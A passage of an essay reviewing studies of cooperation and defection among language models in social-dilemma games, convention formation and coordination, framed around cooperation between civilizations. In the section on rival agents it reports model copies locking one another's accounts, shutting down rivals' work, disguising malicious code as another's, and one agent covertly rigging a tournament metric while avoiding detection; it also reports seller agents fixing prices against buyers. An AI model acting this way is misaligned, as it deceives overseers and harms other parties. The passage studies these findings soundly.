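| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning model cooperated less than the ordinary one in every model family. But the drop was slight for Claude, and DeepSeek's ordinary model hardly cooperated either, so other differences between developers must also matter a great deal. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o itself reason in fifteen steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 per cent.

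They suggest that training on human feedback makes models generous by default, and that reasoning techniques may carry over a competitive approach from work on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They acknowledge that this is a guess. A simpler explanation is that a model that reasons through a one-shot prisoner's dilemma arrives at the textbook argument for defecting. GPT-4o's generosity would then be a habit that disappears with reflection, which would count against the view that reflection produces cooperation.

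Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more o1s earned less overall. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 had less reason than the students to protect a relationship.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer public goods game. Seven agents running the same model played fifteen rounds with 20 tokens each per round, and could choose to join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with a similar design. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

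More reasoning didn't always mean smaller contributions, though. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run, and its agents earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. They also punished more, relative to how often they rewarded, than any other model's agents, which may explain their low earnings.

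Newer models defect even without extended reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the smaller Qwen3-30B, and the older GPT-4o, and instructed each to maximize its own points. In single rounds of four social dilemmas, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Every model received the same instruction, so the instruction can't explain this difference.

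### When cooperation serves an agent's own interest

Defecting in a single round is what standard game theory recommends, so these results don't show that capable models are bad at cooperating when it would benefit them. Tewolde and colleagues tested that by changing the rules of the same four games in several ways:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round.
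- Under reputation, players change partners every round and see a record of each new partner's recent behaviour. A fuller version also covers the partner's earlier partners.
- Under mediation, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose rule they know, such as cooperating only if everyone has handed over their decision.
- Under contracts, players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

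In the study's prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If they sign a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2, a lone defector ends up with 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain cooperation in equilibrium, although universal defection remains an equilibrium. The models did much better under some rules than others. In the following table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

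| Rules | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no changes | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o, the most generous model in a single round, earned the least under repetition, mediation and contracts. The newer models usually cited their own gain as the reason for cooperating. This resembles the result for the students. Greater ability seems to help agents find cooperation that benefits them, without making them more willing to cooperate when they don't benefit.

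Mediation and contracts need an authority to carry them out, which civilizations that have never met lack. Repetition needs no authority, but the same partners must keep meeting. Reputation is the closest of the four mechanisms to the test at first contact that Stevens imagines, but it was the least effective. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

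Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the reputation games may have gone badly partly because the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting histories. He cautions that another design might change the ranking. If he is right about the norm, a civilization with a long record of good behaviour would be admitted only if that behaviour was also good by the standards of whoever was reading the record.

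### Models told that they are alike

The earlier work on similarity-based equilibria suggests that similarity might give agents a reason to cooperate even in a single round. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine language models in a single prisoner's dilemma, after telling each one how similar it was to the other player on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent.

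An evidential reasoner should switch at roughly that point. With the contract example's original payoffs, the threshold is 75 per cent if a player who doesn't make the same choice does the opposite, and 50 per cent if he defects, which is what the models most often assumed. The models also mentioned superrationality more often in their written reasoning as the score rose.

Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, sometimes explaining that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent and stopped as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. A superrational agent would therefore do badly against some of today's models, even after hearing that they were exactly alike.

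The researchers note that more capable models seem to view evidential decision theory more favourably, citing Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and earlier work by Oesterheld and colleagues. If greater intelligence led every kind of mind to favour the theory, Hofstadter's argument would be much more likely to work between civilizations. But the models have almost certainly trained on philosophers' writing on the subject, so they are not discovering the theory independently.

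Models also cooperated on poor evidence of similarity. In one test, researchers told five of the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which has no bearing on how anyone plays. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100 per cent. Models also tended to overestimate their similarity to others when they judged it themselves. On very difficult exam questions, they gave high similarity ratings to models whose answers often differed from their own. An agent might therefore be able to exploit these models just by claiming to be similar to them.

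The effect was much weaker with more than two players. This suggests that cooperation would be harder in a large cluster, because each member would have to rely on its similarity to many others at once.

### Rivals that settle on a tournament

Agents' instructions sometimes conflict outright. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as someone else's.

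In 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98 per cent of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. This is some of the better evidence that stronger models can end a conflict more cooperatively. However, Anthropic points out that the stronger Mythos models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards. If the rival could not recover from being locked out, a truce might never follow.

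In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament to measure how well the program performed in each language, with the winner owning the code. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost to the one working in Rust and gave up their original instructions. The Rust agent had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so. The tournament ended the fighting, but the choice of measure largely decided who won, much as the choice between Nash's rule and its alternatives does.

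Anthropic doesn't test why the agents chose this solution, but training is a likely explanation. Programmers often settle arguments about languages by measuring speed, and a model's training text would include many examples. The three agents were also copies, so a proposal that seemed fair to one would probably seem fair to the others. A better test would use models from different developers, particularly in a dispute that human custom doesn't already settle.

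Hofstadter was right that agents who reason alike tend to act alike, but this can also lead copies to fail together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma run by Anthropic, agents that could communicate all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. When agents shared a job queue but could not coordinate, one run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Cooperation between copies can also harm other people. Anthropic placed agents in a market as competing sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit, and they cooperated at the buyers' expense. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

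### Agreeing on an arbitrary convention

Copies of the same model often make the same arbitrary choice. When 30 agents built on one model started a programming project at the same moment, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Two of the agents picked at random would have matched at least 35 per cent of the time, although they could have chosen almost any name. In another of Anthropic's experiments, several agents independently called their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

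*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied how language models reach a convention by interacting. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose a name from a list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters and didn't know that it belonged to a larger population. Each population still settled on a single name. Populations settled on some names much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no initial preference.

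This shows that a group can form a convention without a leader or a shared plan. But the agents did so by building up precedents, which civilizations that have never met can't do. The collective bias also makes a distant group harder to predict, because knowing exactly how one member would choose alone might not reveal which convention the whole population had adopted.

Conventions formed in training can also make agents worse partners for outsiders. Hu and colleagues (2020) showed this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. Agents that had trained by playing with copies of themselves scored about 24 out of 25 together, but averaged less than 3 when paired with agents from separate runs of the same training. Each pair had developed a private code,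 in which a hint about a colour might mean that the partner should play a particular card.

Other-play prevents some of these codes by training each agent with a partner for whom the interchangeable parts of the game, such as the colours, have been shuffled. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a version of the earlier problem of several equally good options and a slightly worse unique one. Two players score if they pull the same one of ten levers, nine of which are worth 1 and one 0.9. Agents trained with copies of themselves pick one of the nine and usually fail to match strangers, while agents trained by other-play pull the 0.9 lever. In Hanabi, the best version of the method raised the score of separately trained agents playing together to about 22.

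Off-belief learning, a 2021 method from a team that also included Hu, closed most of the remaining gap between agents' scores with separately trained partners and their scores with the partners they trained with. *Cross-environment cooperation enables zero-shot multi-agent coordination* (Jha et al., 2025) showed that practising in many different environments helped agents work with new partners.

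In the Hanabi work, though, the separately trained agents all used other-play, and the researchers had told them which features of the game were interchangeable. The researchers had in effect chosen how the agents would form a convention. Two civilizations that each invented their own version of other-play might disagree about which features are interchangeable, and could then fail to coordinate for the same reason as the original agents.

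### An optimizer trained alone

The most direct challenge to the idea that intelligence brings cooperation comes from Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. The lead author is an independent researcher and the other four work at Google DeepMind. They present an argument, not an experiment, and they use "cooperation" more broadly than game theorists do, for the process by which a society finds its way to good equilibria and away from bad ones. The argument goes like this:

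1. Developers train AI systems mostly on fixed text, fixed rewards and fixed tests, none of which react to the system.
2. Once the system is in use, people, institutions and other AIs change their behaviour in response to it.
3. The patterns it learned then stop holding, and they stop sooner the harder it exploits them.
4. Greater capability can therefore make the problem worse, even if the system performs its own task perfectly.

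In one example, rival booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and some that are officially full end the evening with empty tables, even though each system did what its designers wanted.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a superintelligence would struggle to predict how everyone would react, because its own arrival creates situations with no precedent and others will react to its predictions. If it models them modelling it, the reasoning never ends unless it treats their behaviour as fixed at some point. This is a serious difficulty in markets and politics, but two FairBots avoid the same regress with a short proof. A superintelligence much stronger than everyone else might also not need to predict their reactions in any detail.

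They also reject the view that competition will solve the problem, because AI systems often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, without the lasting relationships in which competition favours cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues' results fit this well. With the same models, selection eliminated what little cooperation there was in single rounds but raised it almost to the maximum when rounds were repeated.

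The argument is weaker as a forecast about superintelligence in general, because it concerns systems that developers build in a particular way, and developers could train future systems among partners that adapt. Trivedi and colleagues say that if scale were enough, failures in multiplayer games should diminish as models improve. Anthropic's truces suggest that some of these failures do diminish, at least among copies of one model.

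### What shared origins hide

Nearly all of this evidence about AI comes from systems with a common background. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing, and their developers train them in similar ways. Any agreement between them may come from that background and have little to do with their intelligence.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that every intelligent mind would find a certain convention, and then learns that several language models have all found it. If their shared training would have led them all to it 95 per cent of the time anyway, her estimate should rise only to about 21 per cent. If civilizations with separate histories had all found it instead, and would otherwise have done so only 10 per cent of the time, her estimate should rise to about 71 per cent.

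Failures are more informative than successes because agents that share a language, a culture and sometimes even the same code still sabotage one another, misread one another's records and develop incompatible codes. Strangers would face the same problems with less in common to help them. They might be far more capable than any current model and so avoid some of these mistakes, but the evidence so far gives no reason to expect that capability alone would be enough.

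Cooperation based on likeness might also exclude the very different minds that Stevens wants to include. A civilization that behaved like the six models whose cooperation depended on the similarity score could cooperate reliably with its own copies and similar minds, but treat very different minds as it would treat any stranger in a single prisoner's dilemma.
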